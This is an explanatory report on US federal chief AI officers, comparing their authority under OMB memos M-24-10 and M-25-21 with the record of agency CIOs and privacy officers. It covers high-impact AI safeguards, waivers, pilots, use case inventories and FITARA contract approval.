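# What the record of government CIOs and privacy officers suggests about agency AI officers

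## How Congress came to create chief officers, and how AI officers differ

A chief AI officer leads a US federal agency's use of artificial intelligence, advises the agency's head on it and oversees how the agency manages the risks. Since 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding management instructions to agencies, has required nearly every executive branch agency to name one. AI officers are the latest in a line of "chief officers" that Congress began in 1990 with finance and later extended to information technology, privacy and data. The older officers have long dealt with the problem that AI officers now face, which is how to stop or correct a risky purchase or a harmful use of technology when they work for the agency's head and do not run its programs.

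Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, counted 961 federal AI contracts in 2024 and 1,743 in 2026, while the potential value of the awards rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounts for about $90 billion of that. Other agencies' totals are much smaller ($138 million at the Department of Health and Human Services, for example), but a contract's price is a poor guide to the harm it can do. A cheap model that helps decide who receives a benefit may matter more to the public than an expensive one that sorts spare parts.

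### Why Congress answers failures by naming an official

When an agency loses track of its money or spends heavily on a computer system that never works, Congress could write detailed rules, which become outdated, or cut the agency's budget, which hurts the people the agency serves. Making one official responsible has fewer drawbacks than either. A department secretary is responsible for so much that he or she can plausibly claim not to know about a problem in the accounts, but a chief financial officer testifying about them can't. The title is also meant to get a specialist into the meetings where agency leaders decide what to fund.

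Congress set the pattern with the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990. It found that the government was losing billions of dollars a year to fraud, waste, abuse and mismanagement, and it required a chief financial officer in each of the largest departments and agencies. The act now covers 24 agencies, known as the "CFO Act agencies", and OMB still uses that list to identify the agencies with the heaviest duties on AI. Congress turned next to information technology, after Senator William Cohen published *Computer Chaos*, a 1994 report on wasteful federal computer buying.

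| Year | Law | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Chief Financial Officers Act | A chief financial officer at each of the largest agencies |
| 1996 | Clinger-Cohen Act | A chief information officer (CIO), responsible for the agency's information technology |
| 2002 | Homeland Security Act, section 222 | A privacy officer at the new Department of Homeland Security |
| 2004 | Consolidated Appropriations Act for fiscal 2005 | Chief privacy officers at agencies more widely |
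| 2007 | Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act | Privacy and civil liberties officers at a group of agencies, most with security or intelligence work |
| 2014 | Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA) | No new post, but a say for CIOs over IT budgets and contracts |
| 2018 | Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act (Evidence Act) | A chief data officer at each agency |

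Congress rarely got an office right the first time. An earlier law had required each agency to have a "senior official" for information management, and the Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 turned that official into a CIO. CIOs still had too little influence over spending eighteen years later, when Congress passed FITARA.

Privacy officers have a more complicated history. Congress legislated first for one department, then for agencies generally through a spending bill, then for a group of mostly security agencies. Meanwhile, OMB told agencies in a 2005 memo to designate a senior official for privacy. Many federal privacy officers therefore hold posts based partly on statute and partly on OMB instruction, which makes them the nearest precedent for AI officers.

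Congress can easily create a title without giving the person who holds it much else. Jules Polonetsky, who was chief privacy officer at the internet companies DoubleClick and AOL in the early 2000s, argued in Axios' *A chief privacy officer's view of CAIOs* (2024) that the new AI officers need proper tools, staff and authority: "Otherwise, they can just be for show."

### How the AI officer arose

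Congress considered creating AI officers before the White House required them. According to FedScoop, a Senate committee approved the AI LEAD Act, a bill to establish chief AI officers in law, in July 2023. That October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI safety and use, which required agencies to designate a chief AI officer. A few agencies did not wait for further guidance. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the rest of government, had its officer in place by November.

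OMB director Shalanda Young followed with working instructions on March 28, 2024, in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), usually called M-24-10. The memorandum gave every agency 60 days to designate an officer to coordinate the agency's use of AI, promote innovation with it and manage its risks. Agencies could give the post to an existing official such as the CIO, but at the CFO Act agencies, AI had to be a primary role of whoever held it, as distinct from data or IT in general.

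President Trump revoked the post's founding order, Executive Order 14110, on returning to office in January 2025. For about ten weeks, agencies still had AI officers under M-24-10, a memo based on the revoked order. On April 3, 2025, OMB's new director, Russell Vought, replaced that memo with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which again gave each agency 60 days to "retain or designate" a chief AI officer. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* also describes broad continuity, listing AI officers, procurement reforms and public inventories of AI uses among the structures that survived the change of administration.

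The emphasis changed between the Biden and Trump administrations. Denford and colleagues call the Biden approach "governance-led adoption" and the Trump approach "adoption-led governance". They base this on the orders and memos, and on the careers of the officials who sat on the interagency council of AI officers. Their evidence on careers is thin, since they identified only 17 members of the Biden council and nine of Trump's, but the memos support their reading. Young wanted officers to take primary responsibility for carrying out her memo, including its risk controls. Vought wants them to "champion their agency's AI goals" while still overseeing compliance with rules for high-impact AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

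In September 2026 Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI, exempts old rules, contracts and grants, and gives the President's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Only some agencies have changed the title of their chief AI officer, and the post is the same under either name. In October 2026 GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* listed a "chief SI officer" at the Treasury and at the Federal Trade Commission and an acting "chief super intelligence officer" at Health and Human Services, while most other agencies kept the older title.

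### A post in statute and a post in a memo

The renaming illustrates the AI officer's legal status. A president can change the officer's title immediately because the executive branch created the post. By contrast, the definition of artificial intelligence is in a statute, so the science adviser can only draft a replacement and send it to Congress.

An act of Congress creates a statutory office, and only another act can abolish it. An agency head who dislikes having a CIO can ignore the CIO's advice or shrink the CIO's staff, but cannot lawfully go without one. An OMB memo also binds agencies, and they have good reason to obey it because OMB reviews their budgets. But its force comes from the President's authority over the executive branch, and a later OMB director can rewrite or withdraw it without asking Congress.

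Vought's revision shows how easily that happens. He lowered the minimum grade that Young had set for AI officers at smaller agencies from 15, the top of the general federal pay scale, to 14. He also dropped the rule that AI must be a primary role of the officer at the largest agencies. Neither change is dramatic, but each would have needed a vote in both houses if the original terms had been in an act.

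Some of the requirements related to the officer do rest on statute. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance of this kind, and is the basis for the compliance plans that agencies must publish every two years until 2036. The Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in 2022, requires each agency's yearly list of its AI uses, called the use case inventory. For the officer, however, Vought cites two of Trump's executive orders, from 2020 and 2025. If a future president withdrew both the orders and the memo, agencies would still have to publish an inventory, but most would no longer have to employ the officer who compiles it.

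The memo is weaker than a statute in two further ways. It leaves every other official's legal authority intact, so in a dispute with a CIO over a contract, an AI officer can cite only an OMB instruction against the CIO's authority under an act of Congress. It also creates no rights for the public, as Vought states in a footnote, so a person harmed by an agency's AI has little to enforce in court if the officer fails to act. The AI officer submits formal reports to OMB, whereas the Homeland Security Act requires that department's privacy officer to report to Congress every year.

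Congress has had chances to write the AI officer post into law. Representatives Gerry Connolly and Andrew Garbarino introduced a House version of the AI LEAD Act in June 2024, and an aide to Connolly told FedScoop that it would codify the post in Biden's order. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *AI Leadership to Enable Accountable Deployment (AI LEAD) Act* (2024), records no action after the introduction, and bills that had not passed died when that Congress ended in January 2025. The State Department appears to be an exception, because the defense authorization act for fiscal 2024 provided for a chief AI officer there. In late October 2026, GovCIO Media still traced the government-wide requirement to Biden's order and OMB's 2025 memo.

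The legal difference is easy to overstate. The AI officer's post outlasted both the order that created it and a change of party in the White House, which many presidential initiatives do not. A statute protects an office's existence but little else. Chief data officers have had one since the Evidence Act, yet Deloitte's *The 2025 Federal CDO Survey* still found them adapting to workforce cuts and reorganization. The State Department's AI officer post is also statutory, but it has been filled on an acting basis since January 2025. The memo's weakness matters most when an officer is about to do something unwelcome, because the people who want the officer to have less power are then close to those who can rewrite the terms of the job.

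### Four tests of meaningful oversight

Having an officer, even a statutory one, is not the same as having oversight. Suppose that a benefits agency's program office wants to buy a model that scores disability claims for likely fraud, and that the model wrongly flags people with rare conditions. The AI officer oversees that purchase in a meaningful sense only if four things are true:

1. The officer learns of the system in time, before the agency has signed the contract or begun to rely on the scores.
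2. The officer can judge it, which takes technical staff, access to test results and enough knowledge of disability claims to see what a wrong flag does to a claimant.
3. The officer can stop the system or change it, whether by a formal veto, by control of the money or by a review that the program office cannot skip.
4. The officer keeps the job after doing so.

An office can pass three of these tests and still fail to protect anyone. An officer cannot veto a system that nobody reported. Early notice does little good if the officer cannot tell a sound model from a bad one, or can tell but may only advise. The last test is the easiest to overlook because an organization chart does not show whether an office passes it. An officer who expects to lose the job after blocking a favored project will seldom block one, and people outside the agency cannot tell this restraint from a lack of objections.

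An officer who passes all four tests may still approve a harmful system by mistake, so passing does not guarantee good outcomes. But the tests require more than compliance, because an agency can file every document that OMB asks for while its AI officer learns of each important decision only after it is made.

### How far the comparison holds

The record of CIOs and privacy officers is useful for understanding AI officers, first because they are often the same people. OMB lets an agency give the AI post to its CIO or chief data officer, and many have. At the Commerce and Labor departments one person is both CIO and AI officer, and at Agriculture the chief data officer holds the AI post. These officials, usually called "dual-hatted" because they hold the AI post alongside another principal job, bring to AI whatever standing they already had with budget offices and program managers. The offices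 also use overlapping tools. An agency must write an impact assessment before it deploys high-impact AI, and Vought directs agencies to draw on privacy impact assessments when writing it. Privacy officers have handled those for two decades. The older offices also have a long public record, much of it the work of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

AI officers have no comparable record. The first to serve under Biden's order started in 2023, and many have already left. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* (2026) followed 27 former officers. In 2025 FedScoop named four officials who had held the role since the previous administration, at Agriculture, Commerce, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration. By October 2026 an acting officer had replaced the one at Veterans Affairs. Because so few have served long, a period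 without apparent problems at one agency may mean that the officer was capable or that the officer had not yet found the risky systems.

The technology differs as well. A CIO who approves a payroll system can expect it to work in much the same way a year later. The supplier of a commercial AI model may replace it several times in that year, so an approval can remain in force after the approved model is gone. Agencies often cannot inspect the model either. Vought requires an agency without access to the model, its source code or its data to test by other means, such as sending queries and observing the answers, or giving the vendor test data and getting results back. When the vendor runs the test, the officer judges the product partly on the vendor's own work. CIOs have always depended on vendors, but seldom for basic evidence of whether a system does what it should.

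The AI officer's responsibilities are also harder to define. M-25-21 covers only the AI functions within an information system, so the officer may be responsible for one feature of a product that the CIO oversees as a whole. The memo excludes AI that is part of a national security system, and therefore some of the Defense Department's very large spending. There is no AI equivalent of the audited financial statement, which gives Congress some indication each year of whether a chief financial officer is succeeding.

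Because of these differences, the failures of CIOs and privacy officers are better evidence than the successes for predicting how AI officers will do. If CIOs with statutory authority could not learn of purchases in time, an AI officer with only a memo is unlikely to do better unless the memo supplies something the CIOs lacked. The successes are harder to generalize from because they may have depended on a statute, a stable technology or years in the job. M-25-21 does supply one thing that many of the older officers began without, a rule that an agency must stop using high-impact AI that fails the minimum safeguards. However, the memo also lets the AI officer waive those safeguards.

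## What agency AI officers can decide, and how they have used it

Under M-25-21, an AI officer can hold up a risky system by declaring that a use of AI is high-impact, refusing to waive the safeguards this triggers, or refusing to let the system run as a pilot without them. Other officials make most of the other decisions, including whether the agency goes ahead once the safeguards are in place.

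Suppose now that the vendor's fraud-scoring model for disability benefits scores every current recipient. When a score passes a cutoff, the department will suspend that person's payments until they prove eligibility. The manager of the anti-fraud program asked for the model and wants it running within months.

### Deciding which uses are high-impact

The memo's safeguards, known as minimum practices, apply only to high-impact AI. Vought lists 15 kinds of use that agencies should presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, forecasting crime and screening job applicants. One entry covers both detecting fraud against government services and deciding whether someone remains eligible for a benefit, and the fraud score is used for both.

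An agency official can still find that a listed use is not high-impact. The definition requires the AI's output to be a principal basis for a decision, and the program manager might argue that the score isn't one because a caseworker opens each flagged file before the payments stop. Under the memo, a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, which weakens that argument. If an "appropriate agency official" accepts it, that official must document the finding and notify the AI officer in writing. The memo does not specify who is appropriate, so the official could be the program manager.

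The memo lets the AI officer reopen any finding at any time and declare the use high-impact. The program office must then apply the safeguards or drop the score. But the finding takes effect without the officer's approval and without a waiting period in which the officer has to read it, so an officer with a small staff and a full inbox could easily miss it.

The program manager might not send a notice at all. The list applies its presumption to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so an official who has already concluded that the caseworker makes the decision could take those words to mean that the presumption doesn't apply and no notice is due. The wording allows that reading, though it would make the list nearly pointless.

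The score could also go unnoticed at an earlier stage if nobody in the program office realizes that it counts as AI. M-25-21 does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, and a vendor might describe a fraud score that way. The officer's main tool for finding such systems is the use case inventory, which must include AI that the agency is still buying or developing. But the inventory is annual, so a score that the department buys in February could be suspending payments well before the next one, unless the agency's purchasing rules require the contract to go to the officer sooner.

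Young's 2024 memo, M-24-10, had given the AI officer a much stronger position. Only the AI officer could decide that a listed use did not need the safeguards. The officer could not delegate this decision, had to base it on a documented risk assessment of the particular system, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. In 2024 a program manager would therefore have had to persuade the AI officer that the safeguards were unnecessary. Since 2025 the AI officer has had to notice such a decision and object to it, and OMB sees the documentation only if it asks.

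### Safeguards and the official who accepts the risk

If the fraud score is high-impact, the department must test it before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor it, and train the people who use it. The department must also provide suitable human oversight, offer affected people a human review and an appeal where appropriate, and give the public a way to comment. The impact assessment must compare the expected benefit with the department's existing process and describe the quality of the data behind the model. Careful testing might reveal that the model wrongly flags people with rare conditions, but only if the test data included enough of them.

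A reviewer from inside the agency who did not help develop the system must then look for gaps in the assessment. The AI officer has to set up this review process. The reviewer can't reject the system, but their comments go into the file and to the official who will accept the risk by signing a formal decision to go ahead despite the system's known risks.

Vought wants agencies to place that signature at the "lowest appropriate level" and encourages them to choose someone accountable for the mission outcome. A sensible argument for this is that a program manager understands disability claims better than an AI officer does, and a manager who has signed for the risk can't blame a governance office for the harm. But in the fraud example, the person who signs may well be the manager who asked for the model and whose success depends on how much fraud the program catches.

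The AI officer can insist that the department finish every practice. But once the department has done so, M-25-21 gives the AI officer no veto if the tests show a high rate of false accusations and the manager accepts the risk anyway. The officer can advise the secretary or take the matter to the AI governance board that each CFO Act agency must have. The deputy secretary or an equivalent official chairs that board, and the AI officer is vice-chair. The board's role under the memo is to "coordinate and govern" AI issues, but the memo does not specify whether the board can overrule the official who signed.

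Young's rules came closer to testing whether the system was worth using. Her independent reviewer, who could be the AI officer, had to make sure that the system worked as intended and that its expected benefits outweighed its risks. Agencies were not supposed to use AI whose benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" its risks. She also told AI officers to help evaluate authorizations to operate, the security approvals that federal information systems need before they run. The fraud score would have needed this approval anyway, so her instruction gave the officer a role in an existing check. Vought treats accepting AI risk as a separate process from those authorizations.

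### Waivers, pilots and shutdowns

The AI officer's strongest power is over waivers, which are written decisions that exempt a high-impact use from one or more of the minimum practices. Suppose the department cannot set up a timely appeal for suspended recipients and asks to go without one. Only the AI officer can approve the request, after consulting other officials, and the officer can't delegate the decision. To approve it, the officer must find, from a risk assessment of the specific system, that the appeal would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. If the officer refuses, the program office must either build the appeal process or stop using the score.

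The officer must also report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary of it. Even if the AI use is secret, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires the agency to publish how many uses have waivers and how many practices each waiver covers.

The program manager might prefer to start with a pilot in a single state. Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the AI officer certifies them. The officer could refuse to certify the pilot, or certify it only on the condition that no one loses a payment because of it. But M-25-21 sets no maximum size or length for pilots, and it requires letting people opt in or out only "when possible". An anti-fraud office will probably decide that it can't offer that choice. A pilot that continues for two years could suspend thousands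 of payments before anyone completes an impact assessment.

If the score goes into full use without meeting the minimum practices, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. This is the strictest rule in the memo, but it does not specify who must turn the system off. An AI officer who discovers the problem can tell the program office, the deputy secretary and OMB that the agency is out of compliance, but someone else may have to cancel the contract or disconnect the software.

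The officer also has to find out that something has gone wrong. The department is supposed to redo its assessment after a significant change, but it may not know when the vendor updates the model. Complaints from recipients could also alert the officer. Young required agencies to notify people when AI led to a decision against them, giving as examples a denial of benefits and a transaction deemed fraudulent. Vought kept the right to a human review but dropped that notice, so a recipient whose payments stop may never learn that there was a score to complain about.

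| Decision | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding that a listed use does not need the safeguards | AI officer only, reported to OMB within 30 days | Any appropriate official, with written notice to the AI officer |
| Reopening a finding | AI officer | AI officer, to declare a use high-impact |
| Independent review | Must make sure that benefits outweigh risks | Identifies concerns for the official who accepts the risk |
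| Waiving a safeguard | AI officer only, reported to OMB within 30 days | Same |
| Running without the safeguards to try a system out | Only to evaluate a vendor's product or to test in controlled conditions | Any limited pilot that the AI officer certifies |
| More time to comply | Up to one year, if OMB agrees | No provision |
| Chair of the governance board | Deputy secretary, with at least two meetings a year | Deputy secretary or equivalent, with no set number of meetings |
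| AI in national security systems | Not covered | Not covered |

Vought was stricter than Young in giving agencies no way to ask for more time. In most other respects, he moved decisions away from the AI officer or made it easier to take them without one.

Intelligence agencies don't have to apply the minimum practices even to AI outside national security systems. National security agencies follow separate rules. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a June 2026 directive revised those rules and pressed the agencies to adopt AI faster.

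### What agencies reported around the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. The best government-wide source is the 2025 use case inventory, which agencies began publishing in January 2026 and some revised around the deadline. It lists about 3,600 AI uses and excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses, or 12.3 percent of the total. In the 2024 inventory, 351 uses (16.5 percent) had the equivalent Biden-era label, "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting."

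Officials found that another 110 uses fell into a listed category but were not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. In January, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had 51 active high-impact uses and 46 that it had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps deportation officers find leads in records. DHS reasoned that ELITE only produces standardized addresses and that these are not a principal basis for any decision, but an address can still determine which homes officers visit.

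The Department of Health and Human Services listed only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* noted that the department had downgraded several systems it once considered significant for the public. A low share isn't always suspicious. NASA has one high-impact use among 425, and explained that most of its AI is still in research because of the safety standards for human spaceflight. That explanation is harder to apply to a department that runs public health programs.

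Most uses stayed under the rules after the label changed. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 175 of those with the Biden-era label, or 85 percent, became high-impact uses under Trump. Agencies downgraded 32 and upgraded eight. But the 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of which sort threats for FBI field offices. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow, told FedScoop that she considers the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said it can be very hard to tell whether an output is the principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process.

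Waivers hardly appear. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found one in use, at the Energy Department's Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department's AI officer had waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned, even though the department had classified the tool as not high-impact and it therefore did not need a waiver.

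The totals of 110 negative findings and one waiver fit the memo's incentives. A waiver requires the AI officer's personal decision, a report to OMB, a public summary and a new certification every year, and it may excuse a system from just one practice. A finding that the same system is not high-impact requires a written notice and excuses it from all of them. A program manager who wants to avoid the safeguards therefore has more reason to seek a negative finding first. This means the small number of waivers is not evidence that agencies are meeting the requirements.

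Agencies made wide use of extensions under Young's memo. OMB gave them up to a year more to apply the required safeguards to 206 AI uses, which ICTworks' *Critical Analysis of 2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) puts at 91 percent of the uses that needed them. That share comes from the early version of the 2024 inventory, before late agencies added their uses. BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024) reports that agencies had trouble arranging independent evaluations and finishing impact assessments, among other steps. Both take time and skilled staff, and agencies had to do much the same work for the 2026 deadline without extensions.

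Many agencies were not ready by the deadline. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some required information about safeguards. A missing entry does not prove that the agency skipped the safeguard, but the agency had a legal instruction to report it. After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table combines their answers and inventories with the update that DHS posted in July.

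| Agency | Systems it stopped or moved back | Systems it relabeled or left unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Paused or discontinued an unstated number | None reported |
| Veterans Affairs | Retired four or returned them to pre-deployment | None reported; it answered the safeguard questions for 90 deployed uses |
| State | Retired one pilot | Two uses listed no appeal process |
| NASA | Removed an unstated number | One use still lacked an independent review |
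| Environmental Protection Agency | None reported | Relabeled one use as not high-impact; another still fell short |
| Energy | None reported | Relabeled two uses, including Microsoft's Copilot, as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security (July) | Retired three high-impact uses and returned one to pilot status | Relabeled several uses as not high-impact |

The deadline clearly had some effect. Veterans Affairs, which has more high-impact AI than any other civilian agency, filled in the safeguard questions for all 90 of its deployed uses, and several agencies took systems out of service. But the rule to discontinue did not always work as written. NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency each kept a high-impact use whose required safeguards were incomplete, and neither reported a waiver. The departments of Justice, Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security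 had posted no updates.

### Has an AI officer stopped a system?

No agency that reported pausing or retiring a system credited its AI officer with the decision. A Labor Department spokesperson told FedScoop that any use that fell short of federal standards "has been paused or discontinued", but did not name the systems or the person who stopped them. The only decision by an individual AI officer recorded in that coverage is the Los Alamos waiver, which removed a safeguard.

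DHS offers the closest thing to a documented case. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), an agency within DHS, had retired its "Hurricane Score" by July. ICE had used the tool since 2019 to rate noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. It had also retired a tool that scored job applicants' resumes, about six months after introducing it. An effective AI officer might have wanted to stop both tools, but DHS gave no reason for retiring them. Wirtschafter guessed that the Hurricane Score had not helped ICE as intended.

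Other changes in the same inventory are less encouraging. Customs and Border Protection relabeled a mobile identity tool for travelers as not high-impact and deleted the safeguard information it had supplied. It published no justification, although M-25-21 requires one for each such finding where law and policy allow. ICE moved its license plate tracking tool back to pilot status after using it in operations since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard entries too. A pilot is exempt from the safeguard requirements only if the AI officer certifies it. The inventory does not show whether the DHS officer approved the change or ICE skipped this required step.

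ICE's facial recognition app, Mobile Fortify, is a harder test of the shutdown rule. Agents began using it in May 2025. In January 2026 FedScoop reported that ICE had not finished the app's impact assessment, its plans for monitoring, its fail-safe or an appeal process for people it misidentified. DHS was still using the app in April, with no public update on any of these. By July the department had generally filled in the missing sections for its high-impact systems. Perhaps ICE finished the work before the deadline and DHS was slow to post it. If not, ICE used facial recognition on people in the street for up to three months after M-25-21 required it to stop.

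The Transportation Security Administration, by contrast, corrected its label for a screening tool called Answer Engine to high-impact and supplied the safeguard information. It is again unclear whether the AI officer used the power to reopen findings or the agency made the change on its own.

DHS has since given its AI officer more power, in a way that could weaken oversight. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that a directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on uses such as improper large-scale surveillance. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the conditions in M-25-21 still limit waivers of the minimum practices, but they don't limit waivers of the department's own bans. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit,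 objected that the officer can lift a ban with no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public and no expiration date. The National Archives, by contrast, lets its AI officer grant waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

### The OPM memo on hiring

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the civil service, gave agencies another reason to find that a use is not high-impact. M-25-21 says agencies should presume that AI used for hiring and pre-employment screening is high-impact. On August 27, 2026, OPM director Scott Kupor advised departments that much of the AI they might use in hiring generally falls outside that category. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the uses he listed include drafting job announcements, helping to evaluate applicants, checking files before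 an offer and analyzing hiring data.

Using AI to draft an announcement is an easy case, because a person can read the draft and fix it before it affects anyone. Using it to evaluate applicants is controversial. OPM reasons that the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data and evaluates the logic before adopting the AI's work, because the official's own review then justifies the decision. OPM added that human oversight alone does not exempt a system. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

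Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this part. He argued that a tool that assesses a candidate and recommends what to do will strongly influence who gets the job, yet under OPM's reading the agency need not test it for errors or monitor it for harm. He also pointed out that an agency may still use a tool labeled high-impact if it applies the safeguards, and OPM acknowledges this in its memo.

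OPM's reasoning is sound where the independent review actually takes place. If an office uses AI to rank 500 applications and a manager closely reads the top 20, a human may well make the choice among those 20. But nobody reviews the other 480, so for them the ranking is the decision. By OPM's test, that tool should usually be high-impact, but an official who skims the memo looking for permission to use it could easily conclude the opposite.

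The review also takes staff time, which many agencies now have less of. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that an Agriculture Department IT official gave that assessment in October. If the official is right, agencies are avoiding the safeguards by citing a human check that they don't have enough staff to perform. The same problem would arise in the benefits department, where a caseworker with 200 flagged files a day would have little choice but to trust the fraud score.

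An AI officer can still reopen a finding after OPM's memo. But an officer who declares a resume-ranking tool high-impact now has to contradict both the hiring office and OPM, the government's personnel agency, and the hiring office can cite the memo.

### What the inventories leave out

The record shows few cases of AI officers stopping systems, but they may do it more often than it shows. An officer's best work may happen early, in a conversation that persuades a program manager to drop a bad idea. If the agency had not begun to develop or buy the system, it had nothing to list. If an AI officer talked the benefits department out of its fraud score at that stage, the public record would not show it.

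An agency could also begin a project in February, halt it on the AI officer's advice in October and never have to report it, because OMB defines a retired use as one that appeared in the agency's inventory the year before and has since ended. When a retired use is reported, OMB's form has no field for why it ended or who made the decision. The questions about testing, review, monitoring and appeals apply only to high-impact uses in full deployment, so the public learns little about the pilots and negative findings where an officer's judgment matters most.

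The inventory entries are unreliable. In an early review of inventories at 23 large civilian agencies, GAO recommended that 15 add missing information and bring their data into line with the guidance. OMB has since improved the instructions, but some agencies still omit the identification numbers that would let outsiders follow a system from year to year. FedScoop noted that the FBI's use of Amazon's Rekognition software, which can identify faces, appeared in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's list for 2024. In July 2026 DHS deleted its entry for AskTSA, a customer service tool it had deployed in December 2024, without saying whether it had stopped using the tool. DHS also listed an ICE translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed about seven months after ICE had started using it.

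Better evidence probably exists inside the agencies. M-25-21 requires them to keep central records of high-impact uses, waivers and pilot certifications, and OMB can ask for the written findings that a listed use is not high-impact. Those records would show how often AI officers allowed systems to proceed. They would be less useful for counting refusals, because the memo does not require anyone to record the waiver requests or proposed pilots that an officer turned down.

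## CIO control over budgets and contracts

Since 2014, federal law has required the largest civilian agencies to get their CIO's approval before signing an information technology contract. M-25-21 does not give AI officers this power. Auditors have repeatedly checked whether agencies get this approval, and their findings are the best available evidence of what happens when an officer gains a legal right to block a purchase.

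### From advising to approving

The Clinger-Cohen Act made the CIO mainly an adviser, who by law reported directly to the agency head. The act required CIOs to run a process, linked to the budget, for choosing, managing and evaluating IT investments. If a project went badly, the CIO was supposed to advise the agency head, who decided whether to continue, change or end it.

In a large department, the CIO did not control much of the IT money. Bureaus had their own budgets and often their own CIOs, and the department's CIO might have no part in hiring them. GAO's *Federal Chief Information Officers* (2011) reports a survey of CIOs at 30 agencies: the 24 CFO Act agencies, the three military departments and three small independent bodies. Only nine CIOs said that every IT investment needed their approval before it went into the agency's budget. The other 21 said that their approval was not required,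 or was required only for major investments. Thirteen had no power to cancel a project's funding. The law required CIOs to report to the agency head, but only 17 did, although 28 said they had adequate access. CIOs told the auditors that the power to approve all IT investments would mean fewer "rogue" systems, which their offices had never vetted.

Despite the survey results, GAO concluded that existing law gave CIOs enough authority. Most of the CIOs agreed, as did a panel of nine former CIOs. In this view, the law already made CIOs accountable for IT investments, but agency heads were failing to back them. OMB issued a memo on the CIO's role in August 2011, but GAO objected that it did not require agency heads to empower their CIOs or to report on whether they had.

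Expensive failures continued. In February 2011 the Office of Personnel Management cancelled a retirement system, its third attempt to automate the work, after spending about $231 million. HealthCare.gov, the website for the new health insurance marketplaces, ran over budget and behind schedule. In July 2014 the Farm Service Agency halted a ten-year modernization that had cost $423 million. That December Congress passed FITARA, which required the CIO's approval for some decisions on which the CIO had previously only advised.

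### What FITARA requires

Suppose that the benefits department wants to replace the system that holds its disability claims. FITARA gives the CIO a part in the project from the first request for money:

1. The CIO must approve the department's IT budget request, so the project needs the CIO's support before OMB sees it.
2. The CIO must review and approve the contract before the department awards it.
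3. If the contract belongs to a major investment, the CIO can't delegate that approval. For a smaller investment the CIO can, but only to an official who reports directly to the CIO. The department may instead use a review board on which the CIO is a full participant.
4. The CIO must certify that the department is following OMB's guidance on incremental development, which means delivering a system in small working parts instead of all at once after several years.
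5. The CIO must rate the project's risk, and the rating appears on the IT Dashboard, a public website that OMB launched in 2009. If a major investment stays at high risk for four quarters in a row, the CIO and the program manager must review the causes.

The department's CIO must also approve the appointment of anyone else in the department with the title of CIO, which gives the department's CIO some influence over the bureaus. FITARA did not give the CIO power to shut down a system that is already running. The CIO can still oppose such a system in the next budget request or advise the secretary to end it.

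OMB's 2015 instructions made the contract rule more practical for large departments, which each sign thousands of IT contracts a year. CIOs could approve an acquisition plan, which may cover many contracts, and review individual contracts only where no approved plan existed. OMB also interpreted the provision on review boards as letting CIOs delegate to other officials, provided that OMB approved the arrangement and the CIO stayed accountable. The instructions told each agency's chief acquisition officer, who oversees purchasing, to tell the CIO which planned purchases included IT, so the CIO's veto came to depend on notice from another office.

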